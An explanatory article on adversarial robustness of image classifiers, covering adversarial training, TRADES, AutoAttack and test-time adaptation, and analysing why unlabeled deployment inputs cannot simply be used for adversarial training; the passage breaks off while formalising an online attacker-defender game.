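# Using unlabeled test data at deployment to improve adversarial robustness

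## Adversarial training and test-time adaptation: the background

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack their own classifier before deployment and train it on the altered images. Test-time adaptation changes a model after deployment, using the unlabeled inputs it receives. Researchers developed it separately, to handle blurred, noisy or snowy pictures rather than attacks. But a classifier under attack also receives unlabeled inputs, and several groups have tried to use them for defence.

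### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. They computed the noise for GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, which then classified the altered panda as a gibbon (reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2017). The change was 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and people cannot see it.

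The pattern only looks like noise. Suppose that part of a network computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the $n$ numbers that make up an image. If the attacker moves each number by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change to each number stays tiny while the change to the sum grows with $n$, and even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For a whole network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to make small:

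$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's parameters. This one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), raised one network's error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped (86.2% error), while training on the attacked digits reduced the error to 17.9%.

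The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, limits how much the attacker can change an image. In the most common version, no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The usual budget there is 8/255, so each red, green or blue value may change by at most 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255.

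A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly without an attack, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest possible attack, since a better attack could lower it.

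### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on labelled examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

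The expectation is over pairs of a clean input $x$ (the input before any attack) and its label $y$. For each pair, the inner maximum selects the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the model's loss the most while keeping the perturbed input within the budget, an epsilon-ball around $x$. If the whole expression were close to zero, no attack within the budget would succeed.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small versions of the one-step attack:

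$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

One training step then goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of labelled clean images and moves each one to a random starting point inside its epsilon-ball.
2. Keeping the parameters fixed, the trainer computes how the loss changes with each colour value and shifts every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
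3. Any value that now lies further than $\epsilon$ from the clean image goes back to the edge of the ball. This is the projection, $\Pi$. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues ran the shift and the projection seven times, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale.
4. The trainer computes the loss on the perturbed image against the original label and updates the parameters by an ordinary gradient step.

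Adversarial training uses the label twice, first to find the perturbation and then to update the parameters. It also uses the clean image as the centre of the ball in which it searches for the perturbed image. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described this procedure as a substitute for a human labeller that copies labels from nearby points, so a perturbed image of a panda is labelled a panda because the original was. An input to a deployed classifier has neither a label nor a known clean original, so the procedure cannot be applied to it directly.

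To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment supports this conjecture but does not prove it, and they acknowledged that isolated worse perturbations could exist.

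Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images and takes more computation. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Small networks trained against strong attacks sometimes learned nothing and predicted the same class for every image. Seven attack rounds and one update take about eight passes through the network, where ordinary training takes one. Training against the one-step attack takes less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that with a large perturbation budget the network overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs without a safeguard. With the safeguard, all four runs survived, at 50.45% robust accuracy for a mid-sized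 network. Only a multi-step method did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

### The TRADES variant

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a decomposition. A classifier fails on an attacked input either because it was wrong on the clean input anyway, or because it was right but the input lies so close to the decision boundary that a permitted perturbation carries it across. Robust error is the sum of the two:

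$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Reducing a classifier's error on clean inputs can make it more vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the correct label flips every $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows every flip makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can make it misclassify all of them because every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a flip. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the inputs, and attacks can't increase its error.

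Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the form common in practice, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also sets out, the loss for one example is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(x), y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x') \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes. The cross-entropy term (CE) is the usual training loss, small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. It needs the clean input and the label. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far one list of probabilities lies from another, and it penalises any change in the prediction as the input moves within the ball. It needs the clean input twice over, as the centre of the ball and as the source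 of the prediction that the perturbed input should match, but it needs no label.

Zhang and colleagues noted that the label-free term could therefore also be used to train on unlabeled images, by which they meant extra clean images collected before deployment. At deployment, an attacker may already have altered the image, so $p_\theta(x)$ may be the wrong prediction, and training with the term would then reinforce it.

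The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with $\beta = 6$ reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, while the earlier network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.04% under the same attack.

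### AutoAttack and the RobustBench figures

Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, so a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that when a network gives almost all probability to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. They divided the logits of one published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant, which restored the gradients without changing the model's decisions. PGD then gave a far more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

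Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that a defence's developers have nothing to tune:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that rescaling the outputs does not affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, another gradient-based attack of a different design;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image.

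AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but did not claim that it is the strongest attack possible. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as the benchmark that researchers widely consider most reliable.

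The benchmark paper *RobustBench* used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard, which covered more than 120 models at the time. The RobustBench documentation lists a 2019 CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues at 59.53% robust accuracy. Carlini reproduces a later copy of the table in *Initial Query*. Its top entry, a large 2023 network trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, has 71.07% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy. Later entries have done better, but that 22-point gap, under perturbations people can hardly see, suggests how much room for improvement adversarial training had left after six years of work. Robust CIFAR-10 models also still have 4.8 to 7.8 points less clean accuracy than normally trained networks of the same architecture, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

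All these figures describe static models, whose parameters stay fixed after deployment. RobustBench admits only models that use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify, on the grounds that these features often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. A defence that keeps learning at test time does not qualify, so its developers must show that it works in some other way.

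### Test-time adaptation

A classifier can lose accuracy even without an attacker, because fog, snow, motion blur or a worn sensor can produce images unlike those in the training set. Researchers call this mismatch a distribution shift. A standard test for it is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 such corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. Test-time adaptation is meant to recover the lost accuracy. It uses the unlabeled inputs that the deployed model receives to change the model or its input.

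The simplest method works on batch normalisation, a component of many image networks. At each such layer the network subtracts a mean $\mu$ from the signal in each channel and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ (no relation to the weight in TRADES):

$$x' = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

A static model uses values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from its training data, and these are wrong for foggy images. Recomputing them from each batch of test images corrects this without labels. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) reports that this reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3% at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C.

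Tent, their own method, goes one step further and also learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at test time. Without labels it needs some other quantity to minimise, and Wang and colleagues chose the entropy of the model's predictions:

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c)\log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

where $p(\hat{y}_c)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and low when it favours one. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction 0.33. For each batch, Tent re-estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$, outputs its predictions, and then takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make predictions more confident. The step benefits the next batch. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and this restriction matters, because when Wang and colleagues let entropy minimisation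 change the whole network, it never did better than no adaptation. With the restriction, the error on CIFAR-10-C came down to 14.3%.

A closely related method trains the model on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions treated as true labels. Wang and colleagues tested a version that uses only predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and its error was 15.7%.

Both methods rely on the fact that confident predictions on corrupted images are more often right. They can make a model worse when most of its predictions are wrong. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a model of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. Mistakes can also build up because each update starts from the last, a risk that *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) calls error accumulation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution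 Shifts* (2023) reports that some later methods therefore update only on inputs with low-entropy (confident) predictions. That filter offers little protection against an attacker, because a model can be confident and wrong on attacked images. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of attacked images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Test-time training adapts a model without using its own class predictions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, gave a network two output branches on top of shared early layers. One branch classifies the object, and the other predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task for which a computer can generate the correct answers. Before deployment, the network learns both tasks from labelled images.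 When a test image arrives, the method updates the shared layers by taking ten gradient steps on the rotation task with randomly cropped and flipped copies of that image, then classifies the object. The standard version discards the update afterwards, while an online version takes one step per image and keeps the update for the next.

Sun and colleagues compared this with the same two-branch network kept static. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the online version often gained more than ten percentage points and never lost more than 0.2 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy on corrupted images was still rising near the end of a stream of 50,000. Their analysis of simple models found that the gain depends, roughly, on whether a change that improves the rotation task also tends to improve classification. The online version further assumes that the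 shift stays the same or changes smoothly from one image to the next. Weather usually meets that assumption, but an attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each image has no reason to keep the perturbations similar.

Wang and colleagues suggested in their closing discussion that test-time adaptation might help against adversarial attacks, but they did not test this. Defences built on Tent came later and had to combine adversarial training with test-time adaptation, two methods whose assumptions differ in nearly every respect.

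| | Adversarial training | Test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| When learning happens | Before deployment | After deployment, as inputs arrive |
| Data | Clean training images, plus perturbations that the trainer computes from them | The trained model and the incoming inputs, in whatever state they arrive |
| Labels | Yes, one for each clean image | None; the method uses entropy, pseudo-labels or a task such as rotation |
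| Error it targets | Misclassification under the worst perturbation within the budget | Average misclassification under natural shifts such as blur or weather |

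## Why unlabeled runtime inputs cannot go straight into adversarial training

Developers train a classifier against the perturbations they know about, usually small changes to colour values. An attacker can use others, such as slight rotations, colour shifts or artificial weather. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) cite a benchmark of many kinds of attack, on which the best defence was only 3.3% accurate against the worst one. They argue that a defence should therefore include a way to update the deployed model soon after a new attack appears, a property they call adversarial resilience.

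The first obstacle Dai and colleagues list is the lack of labels and clean inputs, which many existing defences need. They ask, "is there another objective we can optimize without this information", and leave the question open.

Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) describe a narrower version of the problem in *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*. They want to make an ordinary network robust after deployment, using a small set of unlabeled images from its new environment. They point out that PGD-based adversarial training and TRADES do not apply directly because both need true labels. Their images may be noisy, blurred or discoloured, but no attacker has altered them, so the trainer can still search for perturbations around the right starting point. Dai and colleagues' defender lacks both the labels and that starting point.

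### A classifier with one adjustable number

A classifier small enough to compute by hand shows what each missing piece does. Its input is a single number $x$, its classes are $+1$ and $-1$, and

$$p(+1) = \sigma(4x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The model outputs $+1$ when the score $4x + b$ is positive. Training changes only $b$, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 1. The decision boundary therefore starts at $x = 0$, and raising $b$ moves it to the left. The perturbation budget is $\epsilon = 0.3$.

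Suppose a clean input of 0.1 has the true label $+1$. The model gives $+1$ a probability of 0.599, so it answers correctly. The attacker subtracts the full 0.3 and sends $-0.2$. The model now gives $+1$ a probability of only 0.310, so it answers $-1$.

A trainer who knows the label and the clean input searches the ball around 0.1, which runs from $-0.2$ to 0.4. The loss for label $+1$ is $-\ln p(+1)$, which is largest where the score is lowest, so the worst point is $-0.2$, the same input the attacker sent. The derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ is $-(1 - 0.310)$, so one gradient step raises $b$ by 0.69. The score at $-0.2$ is now $-0.11$, which is still slightly negative, so the model still misclassifies it. A second step raises $b$ by another 0.527, the score becomes 0.417, and the model classifies $-0.2$ correctly.

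### The missing label

Without the label, the loss is undefined, so the inner step cannot maximise it. The worst point is the left end of the ball if the label is $+1$ and the right end if it is $-1$. The direction of the outer step's update to $b$ is also unknown, because one label would raise $b$ and the other would lower it. In a ten-class problem, every image has ten possible labels, each with a different loss.

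Giving all the labels equal weight does not help. In the two-class example, the average of the two losses is smallest when the model assigns each class a probability of one half, so training would push every prediction towards 50–50. Training needs a substitute for the label. Without outside help, this can be either the model's own prediction or the requirement that the prediction stay the same throughout the ball. A later section covers experiments that use a second network, the teacher, instead.

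### The misplaced ball

Even if someone supplies the correct label, $+1$, for the received input $-0.2$, the defender does not know that the clean input was 0.1. A search within 0.3 of $-0.2$ covers $-0.5$ to 0.1. It misses the points between 0.1 and 0.4, which an attacker starting from 0.1 could use. It also includes the points between $-0.5$ and $-0.2$, which that attacker could not reach.

The worst point is now $-0.5$. One step raises $b$ by 0.881, enough to correct the model's answer at $-0.2$, but minimizing the objective still requires moving the boundary past $-0.5$. If training succeeds, the model will misclassify any genuine $-1$ input between $-0.5$ and $-0.2$. With the right ball, the boundary would only have to pass $-0.2$.

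To be sure of covering the right ball, the defender has to double the radius. Write $x$ for the clean input, $z$ for the received one and $x'$ for any other input that the attacker could have made from $x$. Then

$$\|x' - z\| \;\le\; \|x' - x\| + \|x - z\| \;\le\; \epsilon + \epsilon = 2\epsilon$$

So the ball of radius $2\epsilon$ around $z$ contains the whole ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. When the attacker has used the full budget, as in the example, no smaller radius is enough. The ball of radius 0.6 around $-0.2$ runs from $-0.8$ to 0.4, which just reaches the far end of the ball around $x$.

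Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, arrive at the same factor of two starting from the clean input. They study transductive learning, in which the learner sees the unlabeled test inputs before labeling them. The unseen clean input $x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the perturbed input $z$, so a classifier that gives a single answer throughout the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $z$ must give $x$ and $z$ the same answer. But the attacker may place $z$ anywhere within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so requiring a single answer around every possible $z$ means requiring a single answer throughout the ball of radius $2\epsilon$ around $x$. Montasser and colleagues therefore compare their learner with the best classifier at radius $2\epsilon$, where robustness is more demanding than at $\epsilon$.

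Experiments can measure how much the misplaced ball matters when the labels are right. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) ran adversarial training on images that already carried perturbations of up to 8/255 but kept their correct labels. Training on clean CIFAR-10 images gave 46.99% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while training on images perturbed towards a wrong class, as in an ordinary attack, gave 46.13%. In a further comparison, such perturbations lowered robust accuracy by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes, but by eight points on photographs of house numbers.

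Perturbing each image further towards its own class did much more damage, reducing robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35.44%. Tao and colleagues explain this with a statistical model in which one feature predicts the label well and many others predict it weakly, each with an average value of $\eta$ in the direction of the label. The perturbation raises the average of these weak features to $\eta + \epsilon$. Adversarial training with shifts of up to $\epsilon$ can't reverse them, so the classifier learns to rely on them. On unaltered inputs their average is only $\eta$, so an attacker with a budget larger than $\eta$ can reverse them. In this model, adversarial training needs a budget of $\epsilon + \eta$ to prevent this.

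Tao and colleagues prove that training with a budget of $2\epsilon$ is enough to secure robustness at $\epsilon$, whatever the data and whatever the attacker did within $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a budget below $2\epsilon$ was enough. Raising it from 8/255 to 14/255 brought robust accuracy back to 48.63%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.07% to 80.00%.

An attacker who wants an immediate error has no use for a perturbation that makes an image easier to classify, although one trying to spoil the training might. So against ordinary attacks, the misplaced perturbation ball looks like a fairly modest problem on most of these datasets, and a larger training budget can reduce it, but these experiments used only correct labels.

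### The collapse to a constant output

The label-free term in TRADES, which penalises any change in the prediction inside the ball, cannot replace labels on its own. A model that gives every input the same output is useless, but its penalty is zero, the lowest possible value.

This can easily happen with the small classifier. At $b = 0$, the largest divergence between its prediction at $-0.2$ and its prediction at any input within 0.3 of that point is 0.18. Setting $b = -5$ reduces this divergence to 0.005, but the model then predicts $-1$ for every input below 1.25. Setting $b = +5$ reduces it to 0.02, but the model then predicts $+1$ for every input above $-1.25$. Both settings have a lower penalty than $b = 0$, which puts the boundary in a useful place, at 0.

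In ordinary TRADES, the cross-entropy term keeps the model from giving every image the same answer, because that answer would be wrong on most labeled images. Montasser and colleagues keep this safeguard. Their learner must classify the labeled training examples correctly and robustly, while its predictions on the unlabeled test inputs need only be consistent. A defender who has kept the training data can do the same, but many test-time adaptation methods assume that the defender has only the trained model.

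Bianchettin and colleagues attribute the problem to the gradient of the consistency term, which has two parts. One moves the prediction on the perturbed image towards the prediction on the original image, and the other does the reverse. When training starts from a non-robust network, the predictions on perturbed images are badly wrong, so the second part can quickly spoil good predictions on the original images.

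They measured the effect with an unlabeled version of TRADES, which replaced the labels in the accuracy term with another network's predictions and left the consistency term unchanged. With labels, a larger $\beta$ raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but in the unlabeled version, raising $\beta$ from 6 to 12 lowered both. On undistorted CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy fell from 79.06% to 66.65% and robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell from 45.50% to 39.32%. On the most heavily distorted images, clean accuracy fell from 56.64% to 46.70% and robust accuracy from 26.74% to 23.28%. The network did not collapse completely, presumably because the accuracy term still constrained it.

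Entropy minimisation has the same weakness, since a model that predicts the same class with certainty for every input has zero entropy. Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022), in *DAD*, met this problem when they adapted an attack detector to unlabeled images. They added a term that pushes the average prediction across all the images towards an even split between the classes. The term influences how many images go into each class but contains no information about which ones belong there, so individual images can still end up in the wrong class, as the paper notes.

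### The attacker's label

The remaining candidate is the pseudo-label, which is $-1$ for the received input $-0.2$. Training searches from $-0.5$ to $0.1$ for the point with the largest loss. For label $-1$, the loss is largest where the score is highest, so the worst point is $0.1$, which is the clean input.

The gradient step lowers $b$ by 0.599. The score at 0.1 falls from 0.4 to $-0.199$, so the model now misclassifies the clean input, which an attacker previously had to alter to cause an error. At $-0.2$, the model's confidence in the wrong answer rises from 69% to 80%.

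The same problem arises with any successful attack. An attack succeeds when the prediction differs from the true label, so the pseudo-label on a successful attack is always wrong, and in a targeted attack it is the class the attacker chose. The clean original lies within $\epsilon$ of the received input, so it is always among the points in the search region to which training gives the wrong label.

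Enlarging the ball makes up for its misplacement when the label is right, but does more harm when the label is wrong. With a radius of 0.6, the worst point for the label $-1$ is 0.4, and $b$ falls by 0.832 instead of 0.599.

Pseudo-labels are useful when an attack fails. Suppose the clean input is 0.4 and the attacker sends 0.1. The model still predicts $+1$, and the worst point within 0.3 of 0.1 is $-0.2$. Training on that point raises $b$ by 0.69, the same first step that the true label and clean input produced in the original case. Whether pseudo-labels help or harm therefore depends largely on how many attacks succeed.

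### Clean, attacked and mixed streams

The four problems do not all arise in every deployment. The table separates three kinds of input stream.

| Problem | All inputs clean | All inputs attacked | Unknown mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing label | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Misplaced ball | Absent, since $\epsilon$ is the right radius | Remains; covering the right ball can take $2\epsilon$ | Remains, and the radius needed differs from input to input |
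| Constant output | Remains if training uses consistency alone | Remains if training uses consistency alone | Remains if training uses consistency alone |
| Attacker's label | Absent, though pseudo-labels contain ordinary errors | Present on every successful attack | Present on successful attacks, which the defender cannot tell from other inputs |

Unlabeled data can greatly improve robustness when the inputs are clean. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports an experiment that added unlabeled CIFAR-10 images to 4,000 labeled ones before deployment. Robust accuracy rose by 21.7 percentage points over training on the 4,000 alone, more than 95% of the improvement that the same number of labeled images would have brought. This result is a reason for optimism about runtime inputs only if no attacker has altered them. Bianchettin and colleagues also use unaltered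 images.

If every input comes from an attacker, pseudo-labels are right only as often as the model withstands the attack. A network that Tao and colleagues trained without any defence classified 94.23% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but none under twenty-step PGD, so all its pseudo-labels would be wrong under that attack. An adversarially trained network still classifies roughly 50% to 70% of images correctly at the usual perturbation budget, but its pseudo-labels are wrong on exactly the images where it needs correcting.

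A defender who knew that a particular attack had succeeded could rule out the predicted label. This would identify the true label if there were two classes and leave nine candidates if there were ten. But a defender who knows only that all inputs are attacked cannot tell which attacks succeeded.

Most deployed systems would presumably face an unknown mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which Koziak and Guo (2026) set out to handle in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. They stress that attacked inputs, besides being misclassified themselves, distort the batch statistics, the pseudo-labels and the direction of each update, so the model can misclassify clean inputs that arrive later. No single radius suits such a stream either, because $\epsilon$ may be too small around the attacked inputs and $2\epsilon$ is needlessly large around the clean ones.

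### Keeping only confident predictions

EATA, a successor to Tent, tries to avoid unreliable inputs by training only on confident (low-entropy) predictions. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that a later method, DeYO, had to filter further because some low-entropy inputs were also unreliable.

A model can be more confident in a wrong answer on an attacked input than in a right answer on a clean one. In the worked example, the model is 69% confident in its wrong answer at $-0.2$ and 60% confident in its right answer at 0.1, so a confidence threshold of 65% would keep the attacked input and discard the clean one.

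Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found this pattern in real networks. They compared 71 adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained models of the same architectures. Under PGD, the ordinary models were on average more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones. The adversarially trained models were less overconfident, and their confidence could help to identify their mistakes. Under an attack unlike those used in training, however, their confidence was about as poor a guide to their errors as that of the ordinary models. A confidence filter therefore offers some protection when the model is already robust and its developers anticipated the attack, but Dai and colleagues want to learn from attacks that nobody anticipated.

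Other methods try to correct doubtful pseudo-labels instead of discarding them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one that trains on the classes an input probably does not belong to, and another that compares each input with its neighbours, the inputs with similar features. According to the survey, these corrections work only if the unlikely classes or neighbours are reliable. But a successful attack may make the true class look improbable. A perturbation that changes the prediction will often change the features too, so the nearest neighbours may come from the wrong class.

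### Detecting attacks first

A defender could try to separate attacked inputs from clean ones before training, but early attempts worked poorly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that attackers could bypass all ten detection methods tested. Many failed even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Suppose that a detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ around a clean input $x$. It accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ it either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

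1. Run the detector on the received input $z$, which lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector accepts $z$, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects $z$, search within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for an input that it accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is that close.
3. Return the detector's label for the input found. That input lies within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of $x$, so the label must be correct.

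The search in step 2 is far too slow for deep networks. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing time. Reliable detection at 8/255 would therefore be about as surprising as equally reliable classification at 4/255. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

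The theorem concerns attackers who can search for inputs that evade the detector. Attacks that don't take the detector into account are easier to catch. Nayak and colleagues' detector identified 91.42% of the CIFAR-10 images they had attacked to fool the classifier rather than the detector. Their variety term also favours flagging about half of all inputs as attacked. That would suit a stream split evenly between clean and attacked inputs, but it could cause many false alarms where attacks are rare.

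Even with a perfect detector, a defender who discards the flagged inputs learns nothing from the attacks. Dai and colleagues suggest that people could label a few of these inputs. This would supply the missing labels, so the defender would not have to train on labels influenced by the attacker. The perturbation ball would still be centered in the wrong place, but Tao and colleagues found this to be fairly harmless on CIFAR-10 when the labels are correct. However, labeling images takes people time, and Dai and colleagues point out that existing methods need many perturbed examples to make a model robust. The detector would also have to withstand attacks aimed at it.

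### Reconstructing the clean input

If the defender could undo the perturbation, only the easier problem of learning from clean, unlabeled inputs would remain. This is impossible in the one-number example, because the received value $-0.2$ could be an unaltered input of class $-1$ or an input of class $+1$ that someone shifted from 0.1. Images give the defender more information, because photographs have regularities that perturbations disturb.

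Nayak and colleagues rely on one of these regularities, which is that attacks often change an image's fine detail, its high-frequency part, where people hardly notice changes. When the detector flags an image, their method splits it into frequencies with a Fourier transform and discards those above a cut-off chosen for each image. A lower cut-off removes more of the perturbation but also more of the object. On a network with no other defence, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.37% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.02 points.

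That is a large gain for a method that leaves the classifier unchanged, but the method would be a poor source of labels because it would still mislabel more than 60% of the attacked images. Its accuracy on those images is also well below that of adversarially trained models. The small loss of clean accuracy depends on the detector. Koziak and Guo warn that blurring, compressing or filtering every image can remove useful information from the clean ones.

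Dai and colleagues suggest generative models, which produce realistic images, as another way to approximate the clean input, provided the model is itself robust. But they recommend starting with an easier problem, which they call continual adaptive robustness. There the defender learns how a new attack works, for instance from a published paper or a company's own security team, and uses it to perturb the original training images. The perturbed images have labels and known clean originals, so the defender can use ordinary adversarial training, but no longer learns from runtime inputs.

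## The online setting: who moves when, and what the defender keeps

A deployed classifier answers one input after another, and an attacker can learn from the answers. Ordinary robustness tests leave this out because they attack each test image separately and average the results. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes a simple attack that exploits this. The attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake, then submits that image repeatedly. If the classifier errs on a share $r$ of images, the search takes about $1/r$ tries. A CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate would make its first mistake after about 50 images, so an attacker with 10,000 submissions could make it misclassify about 99.5% of them.

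Adversarial training does not help here, since it usually leaves the error rate on ordinary images unchanged or raises it. Goodfellow recommended models that keep changing after deployment, so that attackers cannot go on exploiting a known mistake. He also explained that developers freeze their models because they can test a frozen model thoroughly, while nobody can yet verify in advance that a training procedure will keep producing good updates indefinitely.

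An attacker can learn more when failed attempts carry less risk. Trying to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance risks arrest each time, whereas someone trying to get a faked picture past an automatic detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones pass.

### One round

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest as a game with a fixed order of moves. One round goes as follows.

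1. The defender trains a model $F$ on a labelled training set $D$.
2. The attacker receives a batch of clean test inputs $U$ with their true labels $Y$. The attacker also knows $F$, $D$ and the defender's adaptation rule $\Gamma$.
3. The attacker perturbs each input within the budget and sends the perturbed batch $U'$ to the defender without the labels.
4. The defender adapts to the batch, which produces a new model $\Gamma(F, D, U')$.
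5. A referee, who has the labels, measures the new model's accuracy on $U'$.

The attacker therefore tries to solve

$$\max_{U' \in N(U)} L\big(\Gamma(F, D, U'),\; U',\; Y\big)$$

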